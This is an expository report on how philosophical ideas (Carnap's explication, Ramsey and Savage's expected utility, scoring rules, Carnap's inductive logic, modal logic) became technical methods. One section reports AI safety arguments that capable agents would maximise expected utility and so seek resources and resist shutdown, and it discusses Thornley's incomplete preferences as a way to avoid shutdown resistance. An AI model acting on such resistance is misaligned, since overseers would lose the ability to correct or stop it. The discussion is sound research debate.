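# Which kinds of philosophical work have turned into usable technical methods

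## What it means for philosophy to become a method

Philosophers have worked for centuries on probability, time, knowledge, obligation and causation, mostly because the questions puzzled them. A few of the resulting ideas later became techniques that statisticians, programmers and engineers use for their own problems. In this report, a transfer is the change from a philosophical idea to a usable method, meaning a procedure that someone can apply and check without caring about the philosophical question. Other ideas were given an exact formal version that nobody outside philosophy adopted, and many were never formalized.

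MIRI's 2013 essay *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* sketches how philosophical problems become technical methods. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the essay, was then its director. His example was causation. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data can sometimes reveal causal relations without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that finds them in seconds. Muehlhauser placed the open problems of "Friendly AI", his term for a powerful and benevolent system, at various points along the same path from philosophy to engineering.

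Muehlhauser also warned that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". Some very able people had called Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, a perfect theory of how to learn from experience. He thought it fell short for subtle reasons, which he did not spell out.

### Explication

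Muehlhauser said little about how the first step works, but Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher of the Vienna Circle, had described it in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called it explication, which means replacing a vague concept with an exact one that serves a stated purpose. In its account of Carnap, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains that this work begins informally, with someone using examples to specify which uses of the word are at issue. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, gave an exact account of "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", but not as it occurs in "true friend".

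Carnap then judged the replacement by four criteria, each a matter of degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives an easy example for applying them, the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet". Under that definition, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit.

- Similarity: the new concept should cover most of what the old one covered. Eight of the nine familiar planets kept their status and Pluto lost it.
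- Exactness: the rules for using the new concept should be clearer than before. The definition decided cases that had left astronomers unsure, though "cleared" still leaves some room for argument.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept should help people state general laws or prove theorems. Carnap's own example was the zoologists' concept of a fish, which excludes whales. Ordinary speech had included them, but the narrower concept supports more generalisations.
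- Simplicity: among candidates that do equally well on everything else, take the simplest.

Making a replacement more similar to the old concept tends to make it less fruitful. Nobody would learn anything from an exact match, but a replacement that people learned a great deal from might no longer be about the same thing. Carnap leaned towards fruitfulness and accepted large departures from ordinary usage.

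His treatment of "confirmation", the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, shows what an explication can achieve. It needs one piece of mathematics. The conditional probability of $A$ given $B$ is the share of the $B$-cases that are also $A$-cases:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 have a disease. A test comes back positive for 95 of them and for 495 of the 9,900 healthy people. That makes 590 positive results, so the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is 95/590, or about 16%.

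Carnap distinguished two exact concepts of confirmation. Evidence $E$ absolutely confirms a hypothesis $H$ when $P(H \mid E)$ exceeds a fixed threshold, such as one half, and incrementally confirms $H$ when $P(H \mid E)$ is greater than $P(H)$. If a positive test result raises the probability that a patient has the disease from 1% to 16%, it confirms the disease incrementally but not absolutely.

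Carnap's distinction between incremental and absolute confirmation dissolves a paradox that the philosopher Carl Hempel published in 1945. One version starts from two plausible principles: evidence supports any hypothesis that implies it, and whatever supports a hypothesis also supports that hypothesis's consequences. For any two statements $E$ and $H$, the combined statement "$E$ and $H$" implies $E$, so $E$ supports it. The combined statement also implies $H$, so $E$ supports $H$. Every statement then supports every other, which is absurd. The first principle holds only for incremental confirmation (leaving aside statements with probability 0 or 1), and the second only for absolute confirmation, so the argument changes the meaning of "supports" halfway through. Carnap later admitted that he had confused the two concepts himself in parts of his first edition.

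Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher of ordinary language, objected in 1963 that to replace an everyday concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language, so a better language removes them. Hempel's paradox supports Carnap, because distinguishing two senses of "confirm" removes it. But that distinction doesn't explain why past evidence should guide expectations at all, so Strawson has a point when that is the question.

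Muehlhauser's worry about leaving something out is close to Strawson's objection, but applies to a setting where the omission could have practical consequences. How serious they are depends on what the user is trying to do. An engineer who wants to catch design errors can use a logic of time that misses most of what philosophers find puzzling about time. Omissions are riskier for someone who wants to specify benevolence for a machine, because the part left out may be essential.

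Carnap's criteria also don't test whether a concept is used in practice. He defines fruitfulness in terms of laws and theorems, and a concept can yield hundreds of theorems without anyone outside academia using it. Explication covers turning philosophy into mathematics, but turning that mathematics into engineering needs a separate test.

### Tools that the later cases share

Much of the later work on causation and prediction depends on a relative of conditional probability. Two variables $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $C$ when, for someone who already knows $C$, learning $B$ makes no difference to $A$:

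$$P(A \mid B, C) = P(A \mid C)$$

Suppose the power fails on one night in ten. A plug-in clock in the kitchen and another in the bedroom each have a 90% chance of showing the wrong time after a power cut and a 5% chance after a normal night, independently of each other in both cases. Someone who doesn't know whether the power failed gives the kitchen clock a 13.5% chance of being wrong. If they learn that the bedroom clock is wrong, that chance rises to about 62%, because a power cut now looks likely. But for someone who already knows there was a power cut, the chance is 90% whatever the bedroom clock shows.

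Such independence greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. Thirty clocks and one possible power cut make 31 yes-or-no variables, and listing a probability for every combination takes more than two billion entries. If the clocks are independent given the state of the power, 61 numbers are enough, one for the power cut and two for each clock.

The logics of time, knowledge and obligation share a different device, the modal operator. For a statement $p$, $\Box p$ means that $p$ is necessarily true, and $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ is possibly true. Possible-worlds semantics defines when these formulas are true, using a set of states with arrows between them. $\Box p$ is true at a state if $p$ is true at every state its arrows lead to, and $\Diamond p$ is true if $p$ is true at one or more of them. Here is a washing machine with three states, where $p$ stands for "there is water in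 the drum".

| State | Arrows lead to | $p$ | $\Box p$ | $\Diamond p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Washing | false | true | true |
| Washing | Washing, Finished | true | false | true |
| Finished | Idle | false | false | false |

If an arrow means "this can happen next", then $\Box p$ at the idle state means that there will be water in the drum after the next step, whatever happens. But the arrows can also have other meanings. The "worlds" can equally be stages of a process, states of someone's information, or bare points in a graph, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* points out.

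If an arrow means "for all she can tell, this is how things are", then $\Box p$ says that she is sure of $p$. At the idle state she would then be sure of something false, which is possible for belief but not for knowledge. To model knowledge, a logician gives every state an arrow back to itself, which makes "if $\Box p$, then $p$" true everywhere. For "ought", the arrows lead to states in which everybody meets their obligations, and the logician drops the requirement that every state have an arrow back to itself, since people break rules. In 1963 Saul Kripke worked out how conditions on the arrows correspond to axioms of the logic, as Goldblatt recounts in *Mathematical Modal Logic* (2005). Logicians could use the same semantics for different subjects because a new subject needs only a new reading of the arrows and perhaps a new condition on them, while the definition of $\Box$ stays the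 same.

An exact definition may still be useless in practice. A problem is solvable if some procedure answers every instance in finitely many steps, and tractable if an algorithm can do so with the resources available in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* compares two ancient tasks. Euclid's algorithm finds out whether two numbers share a divisor by taking a series of remainders, never more than about five for each decimal digit. Trial division factorises a number by testing every smaller number in turn. Doubling the number of digits roughly doubles the limit for Euclid's algorithm but squares the work for trial division. For a number of only sixty binary digits, trial division can require more tests than the age of the universe in seconds.

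Complexity theorists call polynomial growth feasible and exponential growth intractable. This convention concerns very large inputs and can be a poor guide to practice. The standard hard problem is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether a list of conditions (clauses), each about three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. Trying every combination of $n$ variables takes $2^n$ attempts, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis said that every algorithm for the problem must take exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm starts to beat exhaustive search only on inputs with at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. On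 any input that a computer could store, OpenAI's algorithm still tries every combination.

### Four grades and two questions of ancestry

"Became useful" is too loose a verdict to compare cases by. Four grades make it firmer.

- Deployed tool: people outside philosophy run software, or follow a fixed procedure, that embodies the idea.
- Working theory: engineers or scientists reason with its concepts and theorems when they design things, even if no product contains the formalism.
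- Formal theory without users: exact definitions and theorems exist, and only people who care about the philosophical question work with them.
- Informal idea: nobody has yet given it an exact form that others can apply.

Each grade applies to a specific part of an idea at a specific date, because one part of a theory may run on millions of machines while another appears only in journals. Running systems and named users are better evidence that an idea has become a method than the departments where its researchers work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most research in modal logic now takes place in or near computer science, but this could reflect wide use or just logicians changing departments.

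A high grade does not establish how much philosophy contributed to the method. Citations, letters and recollections can usually settle whether the people who built the method had read the philosophers. The best evidence that it would probably have been developed without the philosophers is independent discovery by people who had never seen their work.

Possible-worlds semantics shows how the answers can diverge. Kripke certainly read philosophers. According to Goldblatt, he was still at high school when he learned the axioms of one modal system from a 1956 paper by the philosopher Arthur Prior, and the Dutch logician Evert Beth sent him the papers that supplied his method of proof. (At Harvard, where the philosophers were hostile to modal logic, he was told to drop it, and his main papers came out years late.)

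Several people independently arrived at the central idea, a relation between worlds. Jack Copeland's *The Genesis of Possible Worlds Semantics* traces its development through nineteen entries, from Wittgenstein in 1913 to Kripke in 1965. Goldblatt judges that Kripke's own contribution was to allow any set of points, with any arrows between them, as a model, which made the theory general.

It is harder to say whether it depended on philosophy. In 1951, Bjarni Jónsson and Tarski published theorems that could have immediately given modal logicians much of what they needed. Their paper grew out of the algebra of relations and never mentions modal logic. Tarski had worked on modal logic himself, yet in 1962 he reportedly told Kripke that he could see no connection between Kripke's work and his own. So mathematicians had much of the machinery without any help from philosophy, but they lacked a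 reason to apply it to necessity. This is only a guess, but the philosophical question probably sped up the connection and may not have been essential to it.

### The trouble with remembered successes

The cases below meet two conditions. Philosophers, or logicians with philosophical aims, worked on the question, and somebody produced an exact version and proposed using it outside philosophy. The cases run roughly in order of first technical use, from expected utility to causal graphs. The last case is the decision theories that grew out of Newcomb's problem, and the practical use of these theories is still in doubt.

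These conditions exclude nearly everything that stayed informal, so the cases cannot yield a success rate. Eight transfers out of twenty attempts would leave much the same list of famous names as eight out of two thousand. The selection also makes explanations of success look stronger than they are. Most of the successes may have had a precise semantics, for example, but that would not explain why they succeeded if most of the forgotten formal theories had one too. Doubtful cases help correct for this, as do the parts of successful programmes that nobody used.

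Hindsight also makes a method's origins look neater than they were. A cartoon in the MIRI essay showed one figure for each stage of work on causation, starting with the philosopher Patrick Suppes, followed by Pearl and then Markus Kalisch for the engineering. When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers trying to name the philosopher guessed Bertrand Russell, Kant and Quine. One commenter made the stronger objection that the biologist Sewall Wright had already formalised the philosophers' question and solved it for the linear case, and so belonged with both the mathematicians and the engineers. A history that started with Wright would begin in biology.

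Neglect can also make work look less valuable than it is. Modal logicians overlooked the Jónsson and Tarski paper so thoroughly that some were still publishing rediscoveries of its results fifteen years later. Anyone who graded the paper in 1960 would have seen a formal theory that had no users in modal logic, and would have underestimated its value.

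## Degrees of belief and expected utility, 1926 to 1954

In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed a rule for valuing gambles. A poor man who finds a lottery ticket may be wise to sell it for less than its average payout, because the first coins matter more to him than later ones. Bernoulli therefore averaged the utility of the prizes, meaning how much each is worth to the person, instead of the prizes themselves. In modern notation, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

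$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The sum runs over every state $s$ that the world might be in. $P(s)$ is the probability of that state, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of what happens if the person does $a$ in that state.

As Zappia recounts in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* (2026), leading nineteenth-century economists rejected the expected utility rule because they thought nobody could separate the value of a prize from the pleasure or displeasure of gambling for it. The rule also needs probabilities, and it was unclear what those were outside dice and lotteries. John Maynard Keynes held in 1921 that a probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, which a rational person can perceive.

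Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, could not perceive any such relation. In "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926 at the age of 23, he proposed to measure a belief by how the believer would act on it. He thought feelings of conviction were useless as a gauge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Frank Ramsey*, he had read extensively the work of the American pragmatist Charles Peirce, who deeply influenced his view of probability.

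### Ramsey's measurement

A single choice depends on both belief and desire. Someone who won't give up much for a bet on rain may doubt that it will rain, or may not want the prize much. Ramsey separated the two in three steps.

1. Find an event that she thinks is as likely as not. It must be "ethically neutral", which means that she doesn't care about it for its own sake. A coin toss will usually do. Offer her a laptop if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, then swap the prizes. If she wants the laptop but is indifferent between the two gambles, she must think heads and tails equally likely.
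2. Use that event to measure utilities. Let the laptop count as 1 and nothing as 0. If she would just as soon have a pair of headphones for certain as toss the coin for the laptop, the headphones count as 1/2. If she would just as soon have a book as toss for the headphones, the book counts as 1/4.
3. Use the utilities to measure beliefs. Offer her the laptop if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. If she values this gamble exactly as much as the book, her degree of belief in rain is 1/4.

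In general, if she is indifferent between getting $\gamma$ for certain and a gamble that gives $\alpha$ if $E$ happens and $\beta$ if it doesn't, then

$$P(E) = \frac{u(\gamma)-u(\beta)}{u(\alpha)-u(\beta)}$$

The method takes no probability from outside. Even the coin counts as fair only because she treats it that way.

Ramsey also sketched a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Elliott calls it "somewhat incomplete" in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*. A bigger worry is that each step of the measurement assumes what it seems to reveal, that the person being measured maximises expected utility. Ramsey at first defended this assumption as an approximate law of psychology. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading and treated subjective probability as a matter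 of consistency.

### The sure-loss argument

Ramsey thought degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability because anyone whose beliefs broke them "could have a book made against him by a cunning better". Suppose a man is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. He regards €0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, and for a ticket that pays €1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells him both for €1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so he loses €0.20 whether or not it rains. If he were 40% confident of each, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from him for €0.80 and collect €1.

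Similar sets of bets guarantee a loss to someone who breaks any other law of probability. Conversely, no set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose degrees of belief obey all the laws.

Vineberg (2016), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, notes that Ramsey made the point only in passing, so people still argue about what he meant to show. The argument is weak as practical advice, because the man can refuse the second ticket. It works better as a test for inconsistency, because the two tickets together are worth €1 and he has valued them at €1.20.

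The consistency test is easy to pass. Someone who is 99% sure that the Moon is hollow passes if he is 1% sure that it isn't. Ramsey called consistency "obviously not enough" and suggested judging habits of inference by how often they lead to true opinions. Keynes accepted Ramsey's account of consistency ("So far I yield to Ramsey") but complained that calling induction a useful habit didn't fully explain it. Ramsey died in January 1930, aged 26, with his work on habits of inference unfinished. Later users adopted his account of consistency and mostly ignored the rest.

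### Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same view of probability around 1930, and he made the sure-loss argument central to it. He also explained why a subjectivist can use ordinary statistics. If someone thinks the order of results in an endless series of coin tosses is irrelevant, her beliefs must have the same form as those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown bias.

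John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern needed numerical utilities for their theory of games, and they took the probabilities as given. Their theorem, whose proof appeared in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, concerns preferences between lotteries and is now usually stated with four axioms.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
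- Transitivity: if she likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as much as $Z$, she likes $X$ at least as much as $Z$.
- Independence: if she prefers $X$ to $Y$, she also prefers a 30% chance of $X$ to a 30% chance of $Y$ when the other 70% brings the same thing either way. The same goes for any other percentage.
- Continuity: if she prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, then some gamble between $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$, and another is worse.

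A person's preferences meet these axioms if and only if she maximises the expected value of some utility function. The idea of the proof is simple when there is a best and a worst outcome. The utility of any outcome is defined as the chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, that she finds equally good. Continuity ensures that such a chance exists. Suppose a coin toss decides between an outcome with utility 0.8 and one with utility 0.4. Independence lets us replace each outcome with its equivalent gamble, which turns the toss into a 60% chance of the best outcome. That 60% is the toss's expected utility, and she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

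The American statistician Leonard Savage removed the assumption that probabilities are given in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. His first axiom requires these preferences to be complete and transitive. Under the second, the sure-thing principle, a person comparing two acts can ignore any states in which they have the same outcome. Savage illustrated this with a businessman who would buy a property if either the Democrats or the Republicans won the next election, and who should therefore buy it without waiting for the result.

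Two further axioms separate her tastes from her beliefs. Her ranking of outcomes must be the same in every state, and which of two events she would rather bet on must not depend on the prize. The most important of the remaining, more technical axioms requires that she can divide the world into events as improbable as anyone likes, for instance by imagining long runs of coin tosses.

Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function apart from the choice of zero and unit, for which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The uniqueness depends on assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Someone who is indifferent between winning an umbrella if it rains and winning one if it stays dry may think rain 50% likely and value an umbrella equally either way. But she would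 make the same choices if she thought rain 33% likely and valued an umbrella twice as much in the rain.

### How much of this came from Ramsey

Ramsey's work came first, but the evidence suggests that it had little influence on what followed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never mentioned him, and Morgenstern recalled that von Neumann was surprised that economists had missed such an obvious way to measure utility. De Finetti still hadn't read Ramsey in 1938, when he wrote an essay about Cambridge probability theorists. He first cited Ramsey in 1952, misspelling the name as "Ramsay", an error that Zappia thinks he copied from the economist Jacob Marschak. Savage told de Finetti in a 1961 letter that he had seen how to combine utility and probability before he read Ramsey's papers, though he added that Ramsey "anteceded me in the whole matter".

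By the test of independent discovery, expected utility theory would have developed without Ramsey, but it still owed something to philosophy. De Finetti cared about what probability means, and Savage apparently found de Finetti's work through a 1939 survey by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. The idea that any uncertainty can be given a number came largely from people working on a philosophical question, though the measurement of utility came from Bernoulli and game theory.

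Economists adopted Savage's framework quickly. In the 1960s Howard Raiffa at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford turned it into decision analysis, in which an analyst asks a client for probabilities and utilities, lays out the options as a tree and calculates the best branch. Health economists use von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition of utility almost unchanged. They ask how large a risk of immediate death a patient would accept for a cure, and if the answer is 10%, they score life with the illness at 0.9.

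Savage's theorem itself is closer to working theory. It gave Bayesian statisticians, who start from prior probabilities and update them on data, a justification for a practice that goes back to the eighteenth century. That practice became routine only around 1990, when computers could do the calculations. Designers of artificial agents also adopted the formula, and many planning and reinforcement-learning programs choose actions by estimated expected reward. They have to approximate because exact calculation over every possible future takes far too much computation, a drawback that *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls serious. Researchers have also applied the theory in reverse by fitting utility functions to the choices of language models, as in *Utility Engineering* (2025). The formula leaves open whether $P(s)$ should depend on the action, a question that later divided causal from evidential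 decision theorists.

### Scoring rules

A forecaster's stated probabilities may differ from her real ones. In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, published a penalty that removes the incentive to exaggerate. In its simplest form, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. Suppose she believes that rain is 70% likely and announces the probability $q$. Her expected penalty is

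$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = 0.21 + (q-0.7)^2$$

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7, and her penalty is the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome. Her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.25 if she reports 0.9 and 0.30 if she reports 1. A scoring rule is called proper if, as here, she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. A penalty equal to the absolute difference isn't proper, because she could reduce her expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.30 by reporting 1 instead of 0.7.

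Brier developed his rule to check weather forecasts and did not draw on the philosophers' work. But de Finetti later used the same squared-error penalty to make the sure-loss argument without a bookmaker. Someone who gives probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain receives a total penalty of $0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52$, whether or not it rains. Giving 0.5 to each would reduce the total to 0.50 in either case. The statistician I. J. Good, who knew Ramsey's work, proposed a logarithmic rule in 1952. Engineers now train most language models with the same formula, though they reached it mainly through statistics and information theory.

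### The Allais and Ellsberg objections

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais attacked independence with two pairs of gambles. Savage rewrote them as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
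| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose 1A over 1B, because 1A makes them rich for certain, but choose 2B over 2A. No utility function allows both choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that $0.11\,u(\$1\text{m})$ is greater than $0.10\,u(\$5\text{m})$, and the second implies the reverse. The choices conflict because, as the table shows, the two options in each pair give the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, and the two pairs are identical on the remaining tickets.

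Savage admitted that he had made the popular choices himself, but when he looked at the table he decided that he had made a mistake and changed his second answer. Others reply that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just winning nothing, so the utilities differ. That preserves the axiom, but almost any choice can be excused by redescribing its outcomes. Savage's reply is better as a defence of the theory as advice than as help to a decision analyst, who has to measure utilities from the choices people actually make and may get different numbers from differently worded questions.

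In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, challenged the assumption that people's choices reflect consistent probabilities. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black is more likely.

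Defenders of Savage again call this a mistake. The other reply is to let a person hold a range of probabilities. Her choices then make sense if she judges each bet by its worst case: red wins with 30 balls and black with none, while "black or yellow" wins with 60 and "red or yellow" with only 30. Keynes had argued in 1921 that many probabilities have no exact number, so Ellsberg's urn revived an idea that had been neglected because of Savage's success.

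### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Some writers on AI safety have used these theorems to predict how advanced AI will behave. They argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off by its own standards than another available strategy. They conclude that a capable agent would maximise expected utility, because it would avoid such losses. The conclusion matters because many of them expect such an agent to seek resources and resist being shut down. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes someone whose preferences between cities run in a circle and who therefore keeps paying for taxis, and presents this as one instance of a large family of "coherence theorems".

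Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, found that none of the theorems people cite supports the argument's first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem start from axioms and don't involve losses. Sure-loss arguments constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

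Thornley objected mainly to completeness, which the game theorist Robert Aumann had already called "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, its preferences are incomplete, and no single utility function can represent them. Such an agent seems open to exploitation, because it might swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. But it can avoid this with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley argued that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences.

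Several commenters objected to the wording of *There are no coherence theorems*, saying that a theorem with assumptions is still a theorem. One proved that an agent which nobody can exploit through a series of paid swaps has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out circular preferences falls well short of showing that an agent maximises expected utility. Another commenter argued that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, and that an agent which remembers and respects its past choices behaves as if its preferences were complete. Thornley answered that one can't get predictions from this argument without specifying what the preferences are about. For example, an agent that keeps paying to swap ice-cream flavours in a circle is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but perhaps not if it cares about the sequence of swaps.

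The strongest reply came from John Wentworth and David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagined two people sharing a pizza, each with a veto over any change of topping:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the only offers, they stay with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So they have a reason to sign a contract in which each sometimes gives up his veto, with the odds set so that they get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni more often. The contract fills the gap in their joint preferences. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to close them in the same way.

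They acknowledged the weak points. The two friends plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they need to agree about which offers are likely. The example also assumes that each friend has complete preferences, but an agent with incomplete preferences need not be like a committee of such people.

Thornley is right about the theorems, and his policy shows that avoiding dominated strategies doesn't require complete preferences. The remaining argument for coherence is about incentives. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is pressure towards coherence, and *Math for AI safety* suggests that competition may favour agents that behave like maximisers. The strength of that pressure depends on how an agent is trained and what situations it meets, so no representation theorem can settle it. Some researchers would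 rather resist the pressure. Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being shut down, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats gaps in preferences as necessary for safe systems.

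## Inductive logic and universal prediction, 1950 to 1967

Under the sure-loss argument, a person's degrees of belief must be consistent with one another, but she can choose her initial ones almost freely. Carnap wanted to remove most of that freedom. From 1942 until he died in 1970, he worked mainly on an inductive logic that would determine how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, much as deductive logic determines which conclusions follow from given premises.

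### Carnap's continuum of methods

Carnap began by listing every possible state of a small world. If three balls are drawn, each of them red or blue, there are eight possible sequences. Giving each sequence a probability of 1/8, the obvious impartial choice, makes it impossible to learn from experience. After two reds, the chance of a third is still 1/2, because red-red-red and red-red-blue are equally probable. In a longer series, it would still be 1/2 after a thousand reds.

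He therefore divided the probability equally among the possible totals (no reds, one, two or three), and then equally among the sequences with the same total. Red-red-red now gets 1/4 and red-red-blue gets 1/12, so after two reds the chance of a third is 3/4. In general, the chance of another red after $n$ reds in $n$ draws is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* points out, this is the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which Carnap had made a theorem of his logic.

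In 1952 Carnap made the rule one member of a whole continuum. If there are $k$ colours, and colour $i$ has come up $n_i$ times in $n$ draws, then

$$P(\text{next is } i) = \frac{n_i + \lambda/k}{n + \lambda}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how many draws' worth of weight to give the starting assumption that all colours are equally likely. With three reds in four draws, two colours and $\lambda = 2$, the chance of red is $(3+1)/(4+2) = 2/3$. With $\lambda = 0$ it is the observed share, 3/4, but after a single red draw the next draw would have been certain to be red. With an enormous $\lambda$ the chance stays close to 1/2 whatever colours are drawn.

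Carnap had set out to find the logic of induction, but he arrived at an infinite range of methods, one for each value of $\lambda$, and found no logical reason to prefer any of them. He wrote in 1952 that a scientist may change his inductive method "just as he changes a saw or an automobile", though he later wanted more principled grounds for the choice. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, two defenders of Bayesian methods, objected, it seems correctly, that if experience has to settle $\lambda$, the standard for judging that experience also needs a justification.

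His formula also handles scientific laws badly. With $\lambda = 2$ and two colours, after 99 reds in a row it gives the next ball a 99% chance of being red, but the next 900 only a 10% chance of all being red. That chance falls towards zero as the number of future draws grows, so a law about infinitely many things has probability zero however much evidence supports it. Critics raised this from the outset, according to *Confirming universal generalizations* (1996). Carnap replied that the prediction about the next case is enough.

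### The same rule in statistics

A program that recognises speech needs to know how likely one word is to follow another. If it relies on raw counts, any pair missing from its training text gets probability zero, and the program can never choose it. The simplest remedy is additive smoothing, which adds a small number $\delta$ to every count. If word $v$ occurs $c(v)$ times, $w$ follows it $c(v,w)$ times, and there are $k$ words in the vocabulary, then

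$$P(w \mid v) = \frac{c(v,w) + \delta}{c(v) + \delta k}$$

With $\delta = \lambda/k$, this is Carnap's formula, but its users did not get it from him. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, credit the actuary George Lidstone (1920), the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson (1932) and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys (1948). Johnson had derived the whole family of formulas from the assumption that the chance of a colour depends only on how often it has come up and on the total number of draws. Carnap may himself have been influenced by Johnson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap read and took notes on a 1924 passage in which Johnson introduced a central assumption of the theory, then forgot it.

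Additive smoothing does descend partly from the work of one philosopher, Johnson. But Laplace had the case $\delta = 1$ more than a century before him, and statisticians would very probably have developed it without Johnson or Carnap.

Chen and Goodman found that additive smoothing performed poorly on language compared with rival methods. If neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurs in the training text, additive smoothing makes them equally likely, although "the" is far more common than "thou". With a large vocabulary, the added counts can also outweigh the observed ones. Suppose a word occurs 100 times and "the" follows it 50 times. With a vocabulary of 53,850 words and $\delta = 1$, the estimated chance that "the" comes next drops from 50% to about 0.1%. Additive smoothing works better with few categories or a small $\delta$, and simple spam filters still use it.

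### Grue

To use Carnap's formula, someone must first choose the categories. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much depends on that choice. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does.

Suppose people examine 98 emeralds before the date and all are green. With the categories "green" and "not green" and $\lambda = 2$, the formula gives a 99% chance that the first emerald examined after the date will be green. But all 98 emeralds were also grue, so if the categories are "grue" and "not grue", the formula gives the same 99% chance that the next one will be grue, which after the date means blue.

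The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but so would a definition of "green" for someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps green and blue in the definition of "grue". She would define a green thing as one that is grue if someone examines it before the date and bleen otherwise. The date is therefore no reason to dismiss "grue", since neither pair of words is simpler in itself.

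Goodman's own solution was to trust the words that people have often used in past predictions. Carnap, who had already accepted in 1950 that a degree of confirmation is relative to a language, treated the matter as a choice between languages, to be made before inductive logic starts. He distinguished purely qualitative words such as "green" from words that also refer to times or places. His policy is sensible, but it leaves the most important decision outside the logic.

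### Hempel's ravens

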